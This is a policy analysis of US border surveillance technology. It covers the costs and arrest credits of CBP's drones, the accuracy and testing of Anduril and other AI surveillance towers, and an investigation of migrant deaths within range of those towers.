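CBP faced the same problem with a more expensive technology. Since 2005 it had spent about $360 million on Predator B drones and their crews, equipment and upkeep. By 2014 it had ten of the drones, which are unarmed versions of a military aircraft. Each carried a video camera, and two in Arizona could carry VADER, a radar that detects people on foot and vehicles from the air. A plan that DHS had approved would have added 14 aircraft for about $443 million.

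The DHS inspector general's office (DHS OIG) examined the programme in *U.S. Customs and Border Protection's Unmanned Aircraft System Program* (2014). CBP's Office of Air and Marine, which flew the drones, had expected four 16-hour patrols every day by fiscal year 2013, or 23,296 hours a year. The drones flew 5,102 hours, 22 per cent of the plan and an average of 14 hours a day for the entire fleet. CBP said it had lacked the money for enough staff and spare parts. The drones also could not fly in thunderstorms, high winds or cloud, so the office's long-term goal of flying around the clock was never realistic.

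The two agencies disagreed about the cost of an hour in the air by a factor of five.

| Fiscal year 2013 | CBP | DHS OIG |
|---|---|---|
| Costs included | $12.0 million | $62.5 million |
| Flight hours | 4,880 | 5,102 |
| Cost per hour | $2,468 | $12,255 |

CBP counted fuel, satellite links and maintenance in the cost of its drones. DHS OIG followed federal rules on aircraft costs and added pilots, radar operators, analysts, bases and depreciation. CBP replied that leaving out staff was standard practice, that the rules did not clearly cover drones, and that the auditors had used the full value of contracts instead of the amounts paid.

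The last objection was correct but made little difference to the result. By November 2014 CBP had paid about $2.6 million less than the contracts allowed, which would lower the auditors' figure by about $500 an hour. Excluding all staff costs as well would still leave about $8,400 an hour.

CBP's figure is a rough guide to what another hour of flying costs once the aircraft, crew and bases are in place. The inspector general's figure is the one that matters when deciding whether to buy 14 more aircraft, because it reflects what taxpayers spent on the programme. It also partly reflects how little the drones flew. If CBP had kept to its plan, the cost of bases and ageing aircraft would have been spread over more hours.

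### The arrests credited to the drones

| Fiscal year 2013 | All Border Patrol arrests | Credited to drones | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tucson sector | 120,939 | 2,161 | 1.8% |
| Rio Grande Valley sector | 154,453 | 111 | 0.07% |

Dividing the whole $62.5 million by these arrests gives about $27,500 each, but that is unfair because the drones also flew over the sea, the Caribbean and the northern border. Flights with the VADER radar in Arizona made up about 28 per cent of flight hours. A proportionate share of the cost would be $17.5 million, or about $8,100 for each arrest credited in Tucson.

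Even that figure counts every credited arrest as one that would not have happened without the drones. Border Patrol agents and intelligence staff in Arizona told DHS OIG that they would probably have detected the people anyway, using ground sensors, towers, trucks and patrols. If they were right, the drones were like the tower at Station A, and each additional arrest cost far more. The auditors did not test that opinion, and they could not verify the arrest figures, which came from the office that operated the drones.

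CBP objected that arrests were the wrong measure because the drones' job was to detect people and pass on their location. A drone received credit only if it stayed overhead until agents confirmed the arrest. This rule probably left out some arrests that began with a drone, so the figures could be too low. They could also overstate how many arrests would not have happened without the drones.

CBP preferred to count detections. The VADER flights had detected, identified and classified 18,239 suspected migrants and smugglers in the year, about eight for every arrest credited to the drones. The inspector general replied that CBP's own plan for the radar listed more certain interdiction among its aims. A count of detections also does not show how many people the radar missed, or how many of those it detected were already known to agents.

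Detections depend heavily on where the drone flies. In March 2013, for example, CBP's Arizona command concentrated the VADER flights around a single Border Patrol station, where agents had a better chance of making an arrest.

| VADER flights, fiscal year 2013 | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Flights | 83 | 93 |
| Average length of border covered | 164 km | 71 km |
| Detections | 12,968 | 5,456 |
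| Detections per flight | 156 | 59 |
| Detections per flight for each kilometre | 0.95 | 0.83 |

Detections fell mostly because the drones covered less of the border. The inspector general wanted the limit lifted, because wider flights would detect more people and reveal common routes and entry points. The command's reasoning was also defensible, since a detection that no agent can follow up does not lead to an arrest. CBP had to choose between mapping where people crossed and catching more of those it saw, and judging the drones by total arrests or total detections alone would favour one choice without showing whether it was better. CBP told the auditors that the limits came from outside restrictions such as airspace rules, and that it had since resolved them.

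The drones could also have helped with the false alarms that had overwhelmed agents in 2005. CBP had expected the drones to fly to ground sensor alerts and check the cause, saving agents a trip. The auditors found six cases of this in the whole year. CBP said that the new radar had made checking alerts a less efficient use of the aircraft. CBP had also reported that the drones covered the entire border with Mexico. They were authorised to cover all 1,993 miles but concentrated on about 170.

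CBP credited the drones with 4 per cent of the marijuana, by weight, that agents seized in the Rio Grande Valley, compared with 0.07 per cent of arrests there. It also cited 7,439 pounds of cocaine from operations around Central America and Hispaniola. These seizures may be a better argument for the drones than the arrest figures, because an aircraft that can stay airborne for 20 hours suits long stretches of sea where CBP has few other sensors.

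AINonline's *IG Slams US Customs and Border Protection Drone Program* (2015) quotes a press release in which John Roth, the inspector general, said his office saw "no evidence that the drones contribute to a more secure border". His auditors had been more cautious, writing that the programme did contribute to border security but that CBP could not prove how much, because after eight years it had no performance measures. Their evidence supports that conclusion and their advice to hold off buying more aircraft, but it does not show that the drones were useless.

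CBP publicly disputed the report's portrayal of the programme. It told the auditors that it had no plans to buy more drones except to replace one that had crashed, although its purchasing documents described a fleet of 24. It agreed to set performance measures by March 2015. The inspector general asked that the measures show the drones' effect on border security, not only what the aircraft and sensors could do.

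### Missing and broken equipment

Agencies can measure whether equipment exists and works far more easily than whether it is effective, but CBP also struggled to get equipment into the field. By early 2020 it had deployed about 28 per cent of the surveillance and tunnel-detection technology planned for the southwestern border, despite receiving more than $743 million since 2017, according to Nextgov's *Customs and Border Protection Behind on Deploying Border Surveillance Tech* (2021), which covered another inspector general's audit. The auditors blamed changing priorities, construction delays, a lack of suitable products and limited funds, MeriTalk reported. Most sectors still relied mainly on obsolete systems.

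Agents valued the equipment that did arrive. According to HSToday, senior field agents said remote video towers had doubled their operational capability by letting them see into areas with little coverage. As with SBInet, this is good evidence that agents could see more, but it does not measure how many more people they caught.

Installed cameras also broke down. In October 2024 NBC News reported on an internal Border Patrol memo stating that about 150 of 500 cameras in the agency's main surveillance system on the southern border were not working. The memo described one moment, but if that was typical, the system's availability was about 70 per cent, below even the lowered minimum of 85 per cent that CBP had set for SBInet. Asset assist records would be a poor way to notice such a failure, because a broken camera and a working one on a quiet stretch of border can both produce no assists.

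### Who watches the screens

Remote video towers and ground sensors also need people to monitor them. On the border with Canada, Border Patrol specialists do this alongside other duties. At the end of fiscal year 2024, the Border Patrol had filled 88 of its 115 specialist posts there, or 77 per cent, according to GAO's *Northern Border Security* (2026). Over the previous five years it had added 28 camera towers and 1,450 ground sensors on that border. The 2005 auditors had found a similar pattern in the south, where the Border Patrol had added agents while losing dispatchers.

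The staffing shortage was worst in the busiest sector, Swanton, which covers Vermont and parts of New York and New Hampshire and had filled only 57 per cent of its monitoring posts. Arrests there rose from 1,563 in fiscal year 2019 to 19,773 in fiscal year 2024, when they made up nearly four-fifths of all Border Patrol arrests on the northern border. The Spokane sector, with 167 arrests, had filled 92 per cent of its posts.

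Officials from three sectors blamed low pay compared with other local and federal employers. The official in charge of workforce planning told GAO that the Border Patrol expected these specialists to leave for better careers and had no plan to improve recruitment or retention. In *U.S. Customs and Border Protection* (February 2026), GAO recommended that CBP make such a plan. DHS agreed, said it was hiring and would consider a retention payment, and expected to finish by January 2027. Towers that alert agents automatically would reduce the need for constant watching, but someone still has to respond to the alerts.

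The shortage also makes the northern border's results hard to interpret. Drug seizure events in Swanton fell from 165 in 2019 to 39 in 2024. Officials there said the drop did not necessarily mean less smuggling, because agents were spending more time processing migrants and had less time to pursue drug shipments.

In 2019 GAO found that CBP had no measures of how well it secured the northern border between official crossings. The Border Patrol's two main measures relied on satellite and other mapping data about remote land areas, so they left out two northern sectors whose borders lie entirely on water. The air and marine branch reported the share of detected aircraft incursions it resolved, which excludes any aircraft it failed to detect, just as the observational apprehension rate excludes people who cross unseen. It also reported how often it could launch an aircraft when asked. Neither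 figure was specific to the northern border. CBP accepted GAO's recommendation to develop better measures, and in April 2026 Border Patrol officials told GAO they expected to introduce theirs starting in fiscal year 2027, which began that October.

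## AI surveillance towers: claims, acceptance rules and testing

The Border Patrol has long been short of people to watch its screens, and autonomous surveillance towers do most of the watching. The main supplier is Anduril Industries, a defence company. CBP made Anduril's towers a formal programme in 2020 and had more than 350 of them in use by June 2026. It plans to have about 2,300 surveillance towers of all kinds by 2034, most of them new. The success figures that Anduril and CBP quote for the autonomous towers leave out the share of alerts that are false.

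### From the radar to an agent's phone

Anduril's standard tower, the Sentry, is 33 feet tall, runs on solar power and carries a radar, day and night cameras and a computer. According to Construction Dive's 2020 summary of CBP's account, the radar scans for movement and the tower then turns a camera towards whatever is moving. Software determines whether the image shows something of interest, such as a person or a vehicle. If it does, the system alerts agents, who decide what the object is and whether it poses a threat. Agents receive the alerts, with a sound, through a web page and a phone app, according to HigherGov's *CBP*, an entry in a database of government technology programmes.

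*'A $10-Million Scarecrow'* (Phippen, 2021) describes a demonstration at Anduril's test site in California. The tower, which had a range of 1.5 miles, tracked two employees as they walked up a trail half a mile away. Green boxes labeled "PERSON 90%" appeared around them on the screen. On the border, the system would have sent the coordinates to nearby agents' phones.

The tower automatically steers its camera towards a sensor alert, which ISIS dispatchers had to do by hand. It is also meant to tell people, vehicles and animals apart, which SBInet's radar could not do. A former CBP official told Phippen that each older system had needed three agents a day to watch monitors around the clock. In Big Bend Sentinel's *Border Patrol installs new surveillance towers in Big Bend region* (2021), Anduril's chief revenue officer, Matt Steckman, said that agents had been spending 80 per cent of their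 time looking at screens, and that the Border Patrol could deploy as many towers as it liked without adding staff. *CBP Is Testing Palmer Luckey's AI-Powered Surveillance Towers in the Great Lakes* reports the same promise in CBP documents obtained by the news site 404 Media.

That promise can hold only for the work of watching. Someone still has to judge each alert and drive out to it, and agents will have to drive more if the towers find people they used to miss. Jeffrey Hammes, president of the Border Patrol union in the Big Bend sector of Texas, supported the towers but told the Big Bend Sentinel that the sector was understaffed and needed agents as well as technology. Sending alerts straight to agents also moves the first check from a dispatcher at a desk to an agent who may be driving or making an arrest.

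### Recognising a person is not enough

The "90%" in the demonstration was the software's confidence that the object was a person. Testers would have to check whether nine in ten objects with that score really are people, because software can give high scores to wrong labels. Geoff Boyce, a border researcher at Earlham College, told Phippen that when older systems raised an alarm, "nine times out of 10, it was a cow or a hiker." Good software can rule out cows, but correctly detecting a person does not show whether that person is hiking or crossing illegally.

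Suppose a tower never mistakes an animal or a bush for a person and detects 90 per cent of the people who pass. In a remote valley with ten illegal crossers and one lawful walker a day, it would produce 9 true alerts and 0.9 false ones, a precision of 91 per cent. Beside a popular trail with ten illegal crossers and 90 lawful walkers a day, it would produce 9 true alerts and 81 false ones, a precision of 10 per cent, even though the software detects people equally well at both sites. A precision figure from one site is therefore a poor guide to precision at another, and an agency that puts its towers in empty country will get higher precision than one that puts them near towns.

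Anduril responds that its software learns. Steckman told Phippen that cyclists kept setting off alerts in one place, so the company's engineers spent a week training the system to distinguish them from migrants and then sent the update to the towers. This is an advantage over ISIS, whose sensors raised false alarms about the same ranch traffic for years. But a tower that ignores cyclists may also ignore a smuggler on a bicycle, so reducing false alarms this way can reduce detection without anyone noticing.

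Updates also complicate testing, because the software running on a tower soon differs from the version that CBP accepted. CBP's *Statement of Work (SOW) for the Autonomous Surveillance Towers (AST) Systems*, the contract document for Anduril's towers, requires the company to update the software continuously. CBP must approve each change, and Anduril must document each new version. These controls are sensible, but approving a change does not retest the system.

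General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT), a competitor, also bases its claims on its training data. Mike Wagner, its vice president for border security, said its models learned from what people had seen on the border over the past 10 or 20 years, including cows, people with rifles and people with backpacks, according to Washington Technology's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border*. Such records are more realistic than images from a test range, but they leave out the people whom nobody saw. Software trained on them may therefore be weakest on the routes and methods that have worked best for smugglers.

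### The evidence behind the claims

Most accounts of the towers' success start with Anduril's trial with CBP near San Diego. Phippen dates the offer of a trial to 2018, and CBP's contract document says that the pilot towers went up in February 2019. The document attributes the decision to buy more to the pilot's "success", but gives no result in that passage. An early public figure, which 404 Media credits to WIRED, was that Anduril had helped officers catch 55 people in ten weeks, or fewer than six a week. This figure has the same weaknesses as a count of asset assists.

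The claims have since grown much larger. In a release reprinted by MilitaryLeak (2024), Anduril said its towers had "identified and interdicted" hundreds of thousands of border crossings. Its June 2026 statement, in HSToday's *U.S. Customs and Border Protection Set to Purchase 200 Extended Range Sentry*, refers only to crossings that the towers "autonomously identified". The second wording is more accurate, because a tower cannot stop anyone. Neither statement gives the number of alerts that led to nothing.

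The Border Patrol reported in late 2024 that towers in its Big Bend sector had detected 18,339 "instances of border activity" since April 2021, resulting in 12,192 arrests (release reprinted in Texas Border Business as *Big Bend Sector Expands High-Tech Border Security*). That is about two arrests for every three detections, compared with fewer than one arrest for every hundred sensor alerts on the southwestern border in 2005.

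The two figures are not comparable, because the 2005 total included cows and trucks, while the Big Bend total seems to include only activity that somebody had confirmed as a crossing. A closer comparison is with the 2005 camera tickets in which agents established that somebody was crossing, and about 58 per cent of those ended in arrest. The release also does not define an "instance". If a group of ten people counts as one detection and ten arrests, the ratio of arrests to detections does not show what share of detections led to an arrest. The Border Patrol said that the AI reduced false alarms but gave no figure.

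According to the same release, the towers made 1,686 detections in fiscal year 2024, or about 140 a month, down from an average of about 555 a month over the previous two and a half years. The sector had 52 towers before the latest two arrived, so by the end of that year a typical tower was detecting a crossing about once every 11 days. Cattle and hikers presumably passed the towers as often as before, and when crossings are this rare by comparison, even a small false alarm rate produces mostly false alerts.

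Anduril also makes claims about coverage and range. By late 2024 it had installed 300 towers covering 30 per cent of the southern land border, according to Smith (2026), in *CBP Buys Over 200 Anduril Extended Range Sentry Towers in $363M Deal*. That is about two miles of border per tower, which is plausible if each can see 1.5 miles in every direction. But coverage here means ground within range, where a person in a gully may still be out of sight. Steckman's demonstration took place above a field of short grass. When Phippen asked whether the employees could walk into the trees instead, Steckman replied that they could hide, but the system would "pick them up when they come out".

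The company's new tower, the Extended Range Sentry, is 80 feet tall. Smith reports that it can detect, classify and track objects more than 5 miles away on its own, and up to 7.5 miles away with an operator. More than half of the ground within 7.5 miles lies more than 5 miles from the tower, and CBP would again need an operator to monitor that outer area.

Longer range also makes false alarms harder to control. Going from 1.5 to 5 miles multiplies the area in view by about 11, but the length of border in view by only about 3.3. If cattle and hikers are spread evenly over the land and illegal crossings evenly along the line, the tower sees 11 times as much harmless movement but only 3.3 times as many crossers. For the sensors in the opening example, which detected 90 per cent of crossers and raised alerts for 5 per cent of everything else, this lowers precision from 15 to 5 per cent. Anduril's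 software may well have a false alarm rate below 5 per cent, but the rate would need to be about a third as high at the longer range to keep precision the same.

### Why alerts fall after a tower goes up

Steckman told the Big Bend Sentinel that detections at a new site rise sharply for a few weeks and then fall, with traffic "squirting to the east and west" of the towers. Greg Davis, a Border Patrol spokesman, agreed that smuggling organisations learn where the cameras are and send people elsewhere. He added that the Border Patrol could move the towers.

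A fall in alerts could have several causes besides the one Steckman described. In an invented example, 100 people a week cross within range of a new tower and another 100 cross on the neighbouring stretches. The tower at first detects 80 of the 100 people in its range each week, but a few months later it detects 20 people a week.

| People a week | At first | Deterrence | Displacement | Missed people | Less migration everywhere |
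|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing within the tower's range | 100 | 25 | 25 | 100 | 25 |
| Crossing on neighbouring stretches | 100 | 100 | 175 | 100 | 25 |
| Share in range that the tower detects | 80% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Detected by the tower | 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total crossing | 200 | 125 | 200 | 200 | 50 |

The tower's own log is identical across the last four columns, so nobody can tell from it whether the tower deterred 75 people, diverted them elsewhere, lost sight of them or had nothing to do with the change. A software update that suppressed some alerts could produce the same fall.

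Other evidence can distinguish these cases. Displacement should lead to more footprints and arrests on neighbouring stretches, but deterrence should not. If the tower is missing people, patrols should still find fresh tracks within its range, and it should fail to detect some of CBP's own staff in controlled crossings. A general decline in migration should appear equally on stretches without towers. CBP would have to collect these data before and after installing a tower.

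The public evidence is thin but favours displacement. Steckman and Davis both described it from experience, without giving figures. Steckman also had a commercial reason to do so, since displaced traffic is an argument for buying more towers. Boyce noticed a similar pattern while leaving water for migrants in Arizona, where people stopped taking the jugs near SBInet's towers after the towers went up. Washington Technology reports that a 2020 study by RAND, a research organisation, found that towers in some places had made it harder for agents to catch people, because crossers went out of their way to avoid the towers.

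Towers also appear to miss people. An agent near Tecate told Phippen that smugglers had begun to shine laser pens at a tower's camera to blind it. In *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance*, O'Donnell and Guo (2026) investigated the deaths of migrants within range of the towers. Neither source shows how common such failures are. Displacement and evasion can also happen together, as when a guide leads a group through a remote ravine that the towers cannot see.

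The claim that the towers deter migration has the least support. In the Big Bend release, the Border Patrol partly credited the towers with a 58.4 per cent fall in migrant encounters in fiscal year 2024, but did not compare the sector with others. CBP had been more careful in 2021, when it told Phippen that crediting one asset with a reduction in migration "would be an oversimplification". The release also presented the 12,192 arrests as proof that the towers worked, but if the agency counts both more arrests and fewer arrivals as success, no result would count as failure.

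Neither Anduril nor CBP seems to have taken on the job of finding out whether the towers deter migration. Phippen asked Steckman how Anduril knew that they did, and he replied that this was "a CBP question". CBP then told Phippen that its measures of effectiveness might include availability, reliability, autonomous identification, cyber resilience and survivability. Most of these concern whether the towers are working, and none covers what happens to the people they are meant to detect.

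Displacement can still be useful. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who had advised on SBInet, told Phippen that an early aim was to steer people to places where agents could catch them more easily. But the RAND finding suggests that people sometimes go where agents are less able to reach them. Enough towers might leave no good route around them, but that idea should be tested, because the record of isolated towers cannot support it. It also does not apply to people who switch to small boats, as Phippen found growing numbers doing in 2021.

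### What Congress required

The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending law signed on 4 July 2025, gave CBP $6.168 billion for border technology, available until September 2029. Section 90004, reproduced in the AI legislation archive AGORA as *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 90004* (2025), bars CBP from using the money to buy or deploy surveillance towers on the southwestern and northern borders unless it has "tested and accepted" them "to deliver autonomous capabilities".

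The law defines an autonomous system as one designed to use AI or similar software, in real time, to "accurately detect, identify, classify, and track" whatever it is looking for. The system must also be able to adjust its own operation without a person actively involved or in constant control. Turning a camera towards a moving object would presumably count as such an adjustment, and launching a drone to follow it might too.

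Congress required CBP to test towers before buying them in bulk, which looks like progress after SBInet. The rule restricts the kind of tower CBP may buy but lets the agency decide how well the tower must work. The word "accurately" has no number attached, and the definition depends on what the designers intended the system to do. It sets no limit on false alarms, no conditions for the test and no requirement that anyone outside CBP run the test or see the results. For the radiation portals, by contrast, Congress required proof of a significant increase in operational effectiveness, and DHS eventually had to define that phrase in numbers.

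The testing condition covers only money from this law and only towers on the southwestern and northern borders, although Congress also provided funds for the maritime border. As worded, it would not require a tower on a coast outside those borders to pass testing.

### Who passed, and what they passed

Five days after Trump signed the law, CBP confirmed that Anduril was the only approved vendor, according to The Intercept's *Trump's Big Beautiful Gift to Anduril*. The speed suggests that CBP was relying on tests it had done before the condition existed. Advanced Technology Systems Company, General Dynamics and Elbit America, which had held CBP tower contracts since 2023, could not receive the new tower funding until CBP certified their towers.

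GDIT, the General Dynamics unit, was the next to announce that its towers had qualified, on 22 April 2026 according to Intelligence Community News' *GDIT’s autonomous surveillance towers attain CBP certification*. In the announcement, GDIT repeats the law's definition and says its towers meet it, but does not describe where CBP tested them, how many people walked past, what share the towers detected or how often they raised a false alarm.

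It is less clear whether CBP had certified Elbit's towers. Elbit America says it began deploying additional "autonomous" long-range towers in the Del Rio area of Texas in July 2025, the month the law took effect. The company's $370 million in CBP contracts, announced in July 2026, don't settle the question. The Jerusalem Post's *Elbit secures $370 million deal to strengthen US border security* notes that Elbit did not disclose what the contracts covered. CBP could also have bought towers with other money.

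Anduril's extended-range tower passed CBP's acceptance test in November 2024. The company then expanded the team of engineers refining "the long-range autonomous capability required by Border Patrol Agents", according to its statement in HSToday. Such work is normal after a test, but it involved the feature that sets the new tower apart, so the test result may not describe the version agents now use. CBP ordered more than 200 of these towers for $363 million in December 2025, and Anduril had delivered more than 40 by June 2026, Defense Daily reported.

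CBP's contract document for the earlier Anduril towers shows a little of how testing works, but the performance requirements are in separate annexes and CBP blacked out many details in the public copy. The document requires Anduril to contribute to the programme's performance measures and, where applicable, to its acceptance test report and operational test documents. Boeing had a larger role in testing SBInet. A supplier knows its equipment best, and its engineers can point out requirements that nobody could measure. But a company that helps to choose the measures has an interest in choosing ones it will do well on.

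CBP has a fair reason to keep some details secret. A smuggler who knew the distance at which a tower loses a crouching person, or the weather that prevents it from detecting people, could use that to avoid detection. But GAO published SBInet's 70 per cent thresholds while the towers were going up, and vendors advertise how far their cameras can see. CBP could release the number of trials, the kinds of terrain and weather they covered, whether there was a limit on false alarms and whether the tower met it, without helping smugglers avoid detection.

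Without those facts, the 2025 and 2026 certificates show only that CBP was satisfied. Certifying a second vendor has reduced Anduril's hold on the market, but outsiders cannot tell whether the two companies passed the same test.

### Three parameters

In March 2022 DHS combined four kinds of tower into one programme, Integrated Surveillance Towers: Anduril's autonomous towers, Elbit's fixed towers and the remote video towers of the southern and northern borders. GAO's *DHS Annual Assessment* (2026), which reviews 27 large DHS purchases, gives the most detailed official account of the whole programme. GAO found that the programme had operated since its creation without an approved baseline, the agreed cost, schedule and performance goals against which DHS judges a major purchase.

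DHS policy did not yet require a baseline at the programme's stage, according to GAO. But CBP had been buying and installing towers throughout, and GAO recorded that the programme had already reached the decision point for full deployment because CBP had put up every tower approved earlier. CBP officials blamed the delay on fluctuating funding, uncertainty about whether to absorb a separate project for the shared display, and instructions to buy Anduril towers, which changed the programme's costs and schedule. They expected approval by January 2026.

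The officials also proposed a simpler baseline of a total number of towers and a completion date, which would let CBP change the mix of towers from year to year. They would drop the analysis of whether the programme is affordable but still track its lifetime cost and schedule against limits. There is a practical case for this flexibility, because Congress's budgets are hard to predict and towers improve. But with a baseline built on a tower count, CBP could meet its main goal by putting up towers, whatever they achieved.

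The programme's November 2021 requirements include three key performance parameters: detection, availability and data transmission. GAO reports that the older towers met all three and that testing for future deployments had not begun. GAO does not give the thresholds, so it is unclear whether the towers had to detect 95 per cent of people, which was SBInet's original target, or 70 per cent, its lowered one.

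None of the three parameters covers false alarms, a gap SBInet also had. None is named for identification either, although SBInet had a parameter for that. The full wording of the detection parameter may include identification. If it does not, CBP could judge the towers a success without measuring how well they tell a person from a cow, the task the AI is there to do. A tower could then pass if it sent an alert for every moving object, stayed switched on and transmitted its data reliably.

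CBP plans to finish the programme in March 2034 with about 2,300 towers. GAO gives the current number as both 803 and 830. The lower figure is probably right, because GAO also reports plans for 1,497 new long-range autonomous towers, and 803 plus 1,497 is 2,300. News coverage, including Reason's *Homeland Security is spending $1 billion on 'autonomous' border surveillance towers* (2026), generally used 830. Either way, the number of towers would nearly triple, with about 15 added a month.

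The older towers' good score offers limited reassurance about this expansion, although GAO states that the programme will not acquire capabilities beyond those of existing tower configurations, which is an argument for less testing. The older towers include video towers that people monitor, while most of the planned ones are long-range towers that raise their own alerts. CBP officials also said that the new towers would go to coastal and maritime areas, where radar that detects people walking in a desert has to cope with waves and fishing boats. The testing condition in section 90004 may not cover those areas.

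CBP has had more encouraging results in keeping the equipment running. Officials told GAO that the availability of the fixed and video towers had improved since February 2025 because of spare parts and new radars, cameras and power supplies. GAO gives no percentage, but the improvement matters because, according to a 2024 memo, nearly a third of the cameras in the main system were out of order. It may not last, since officials also said they needed more money than planned to maintain all the towers they were putting up.

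Critics have drawn a stronger conclusion than this record supports. Dave Maass, director of investigations at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, told Reason that studies had never shown that the towers worked for either awareness or deterrence. The public record contains no such proof for the autonomous towers, but that doesn't show that they fail, and agents' testimony about earlier towers is some evidence that towers improve awareness. *Trump's $46 billion 'smart wall' with Mexico bets on AI and scale* (Santana, 2026) reports that Rodney Scott, the CBP commissioner, told Congress that the technology makes the most of the agency's agents. This claim would be the easiest for CBP to check, by recording how many hours agents spend on alerts and how many of those alerts are real. Checking alerts is easier with the towers than it was with the ground sensors because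 the towers keep pictures. Reviewers could look at a random sample of 400 alerts and estimate the share that showed a person or vehicle to within about five percentage points.

Santana also reported that crossings were at their lowest level in decades, which means CBP is tripling its towers while each one has fewer people to detect. In October 2025, DHS dissolved the office that oversaw major purchases, and in January 2026 its officials could not tell GAO how much oversight would continue. DHS had restored at least one part of the office by May.

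## Deaths near surveillance towers as evidence of missed people

CBP and Anduril publish how many crossings their towers detect, but nobody publishes how many people the towers miss. Some of those people die in the desert or the mountains, and police, volunteers or passers-by may find their remains whether or not a tower raised an alert. In September 2026, MIT Technology Review and Times of San Diego published a 15-month investigation that used such remains to look for failures in the tower network. They counted more than 1,050 people who had died within the advertised range of a tower between 2015 and early 2026, according to *MIT Technology Review investigation finds over 1,050 migrant deaths* (2026), a summary by Newsroom America. More than 110 of them died near Anduril's autonomous towers in 2021 or later.

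### Matching remains to towers

Texas was the largest gap in the existing data because the state does not share such records online and each county investigates its own deaths. According to *MIT Technology Review Investigation Maps Migrant Deaths Near Border Surveillance Towers* (2026), the journalists asked sheriffs in 17 Texas counties for records and received more than 4,000 usable pages from 14 of them. Some counties charged between $300 and $1,300, and some records were incomplete or lost. The requests produced more than 1,500 cases. Humane Borders, which runs water stations in the desert, supplied over 1,700 more from Arizona, and No More Deaths, another humanitarian group, supplied nearly 1,000 from California, New Mexico and parts of Arizona and Texas. After dropping deaths without a precise enough location, the journalists had nearly 4,000.

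CBP does not publish a full map of its towers. The journalists started from a list that EFF had compiled from public records, satellite images and road trips, which covers about 600 of the roughly 800 towers. They checked each position against satellite images and spent months working out when hundreds of the towers had appeared, so they could rule out deaths that happened before a tower was there. Greg Hess, who directs the medical examiner's office in Pima County, Arizona, advised them on how to use descriptions of the body and the scene to estimate when a person had died.

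About a quarter of the deaths the journalists mapped were within a tower's range, and nearly two-thirds of the towers had at least one death within range. The journalists also used terrain data to check whether hills would have blocked the towers' view, and found that most of the deaths were not in blind spots.

*Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Occurred Within Range of Border Surveillance Towers* (2026) reports a separate count by Times of San Diego, which focused on the Otay Mountain Wilderness, a heavily watched area outside San Diego. The count found at least 138 cases in four years in which remains lay within range of a tower. MIT Technology Review estimated that a camera would have had a clear view of more than half of those places. Advertised range therefore overstates what a tower can see in mountains, perhaps by a lot, but at least 70 of the people died where no hill blocked the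 view. Brush or darkness may still have hidden some of them. Some of those who died behind a ridge may have crossed open ground in full view first.

### Two people who died in range

José Morales Bernal, 31, crossed into southern New Mexico on 8 April 2024. O'Donnell and Guo report that he walked through the desert that morning within range of three newly installed Anduril towers. Landfill workers, not the Border Patrol, were the first to spot him. He died of environmental exposure 360 feet from the closest tower.

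If that tower had the same 1.5-mile range as the one Anduril demonstrated in California, anyone arriving on foot would have had to walk at least 1.4 miles within range. At two miles an hour, that takes more than 40 minutes, so distance probably doesn't explain what went wrong. The tower may have been out of order, its software may have filtered him out, or it may have sent an alert that nobody answered.

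*She died at the San Diego border* (Perlmutter, 2026) describes the death of Graciela Gómez Hernández, a 30-year-old Mexican woman who crossed east of Tijuana on 14 September 2025. She sent voice messages to her mother and sister as she walked, and in the last one, that afternoon, she said she could not go on. About two weeks passed before anyone collected her remains. A General Dynamics tower stood a mile away, and an Anduril tower 1.4 miles away behind a hill. The Border Patrol did not answer questions about whether the tower in view was working.

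Current and former Border Patrol agents and officials described both kinds of failure to the journalists. Some said that the software had classified groups of people as cattle or that towers had failed to capture crossings. Others said they had too few agents to respond to alerts. Mistaking people for cattle is the reverse of the false alarm that AI is supposed to prevent, and it is harder to notice because agents receive no alert to check. The interviews establish that these failures happen, but not how often.

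### What a count of deaths can measure

A person who dies in clear view of a tower was missed at some point in the detection chain. A count of such deaths does not show how well the chain works for everyone else, because it leaves out the people whom agents caught or rescued. According to GAO, the Border Patrol reported rescuing 42,340 migrants in fiscal year 2023 and recorded 704 deaths. Towers may have contributed to some of those rescues.

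An invented example shows how far a raw count can mislead.

| | Stretch A | Stretch B |
|---|---|---|
| People crossing within a tower's range | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Share whom agents catch | 90% | 50% |
| People who get past | 1,000 | 500 |
| Deaths, if 2 per cent of them die | 20 | 10 |

Stretch A has twice as many deaths although its agents catch a much larger share of the people who cross. Death counts also rise with the range a company advertises for its towers, because more deaths fall within a longer range. The investigation's figures therefore can't be used to rank Anduril's towers against Elbit's or General Dynamics', which may also have been standing longer than Anduril's.

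Imprecise dates add uncertainty. If the journalists know only that a tower appeared between two satellite images taken months apart, and a medical examiner can date a skeleton only roughly, the tower may not have been there when the person walked by. This matters most for the Anduril figure, because the company was putting up towers throughout the period. The journalists still call their total an undercount, partly because about 200 towers are missing from their data. The total also excludes people who passed a tower unseen and died farther on, and people whose remains have not been found.

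The largest gap in the evidence is that outsiders can almost never tell whether a tower missed the person who died or the Border Patrol left an alert unanswered, because the agency does not disclose which alerts it received around the time of a death.

### What Anduril and CBP replied

Anduril told MIT Technology Review that CBP operates the towers after delivery, and that an incident near a tower does not mean the tower missed a detection. The second point is right, but the first is less convincing because Anduril keeps updating the software that distinguishes people from cows. Anduril also credits its towers with the crossings they identify while CBP is operating them, so it cannot consistently treat the misses as CBP's responsibility alone.

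Hilton Beckham, CBP's assistant commissioner for public affairs, said that CBP evaluates the towers on detection, response coordination, agent safety and mission outcomes, but gave no results. The journalists said neither reply addressed the substance of their questions. General Dynamics referred them to CBP, and Elbit did not respond. Local officials in Big Bend approved a visit in July 2026, but DHS headquarters refused it.

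### Do towers push people onto deadlier routes?

The towers could also contribute to deaths outside their range by leading people to take harder routes around them. This concern predates the towers. In Straight Arrow News' *The Border Patrol program meant to save lives can’t prove it’s working*, Josiah Heyman of the University of Texas at El Paso says migrants turned to more remote crossing places after the government tightened enforcement in the mid-1990s around populated ones such as El Paso and southern San Diego County.

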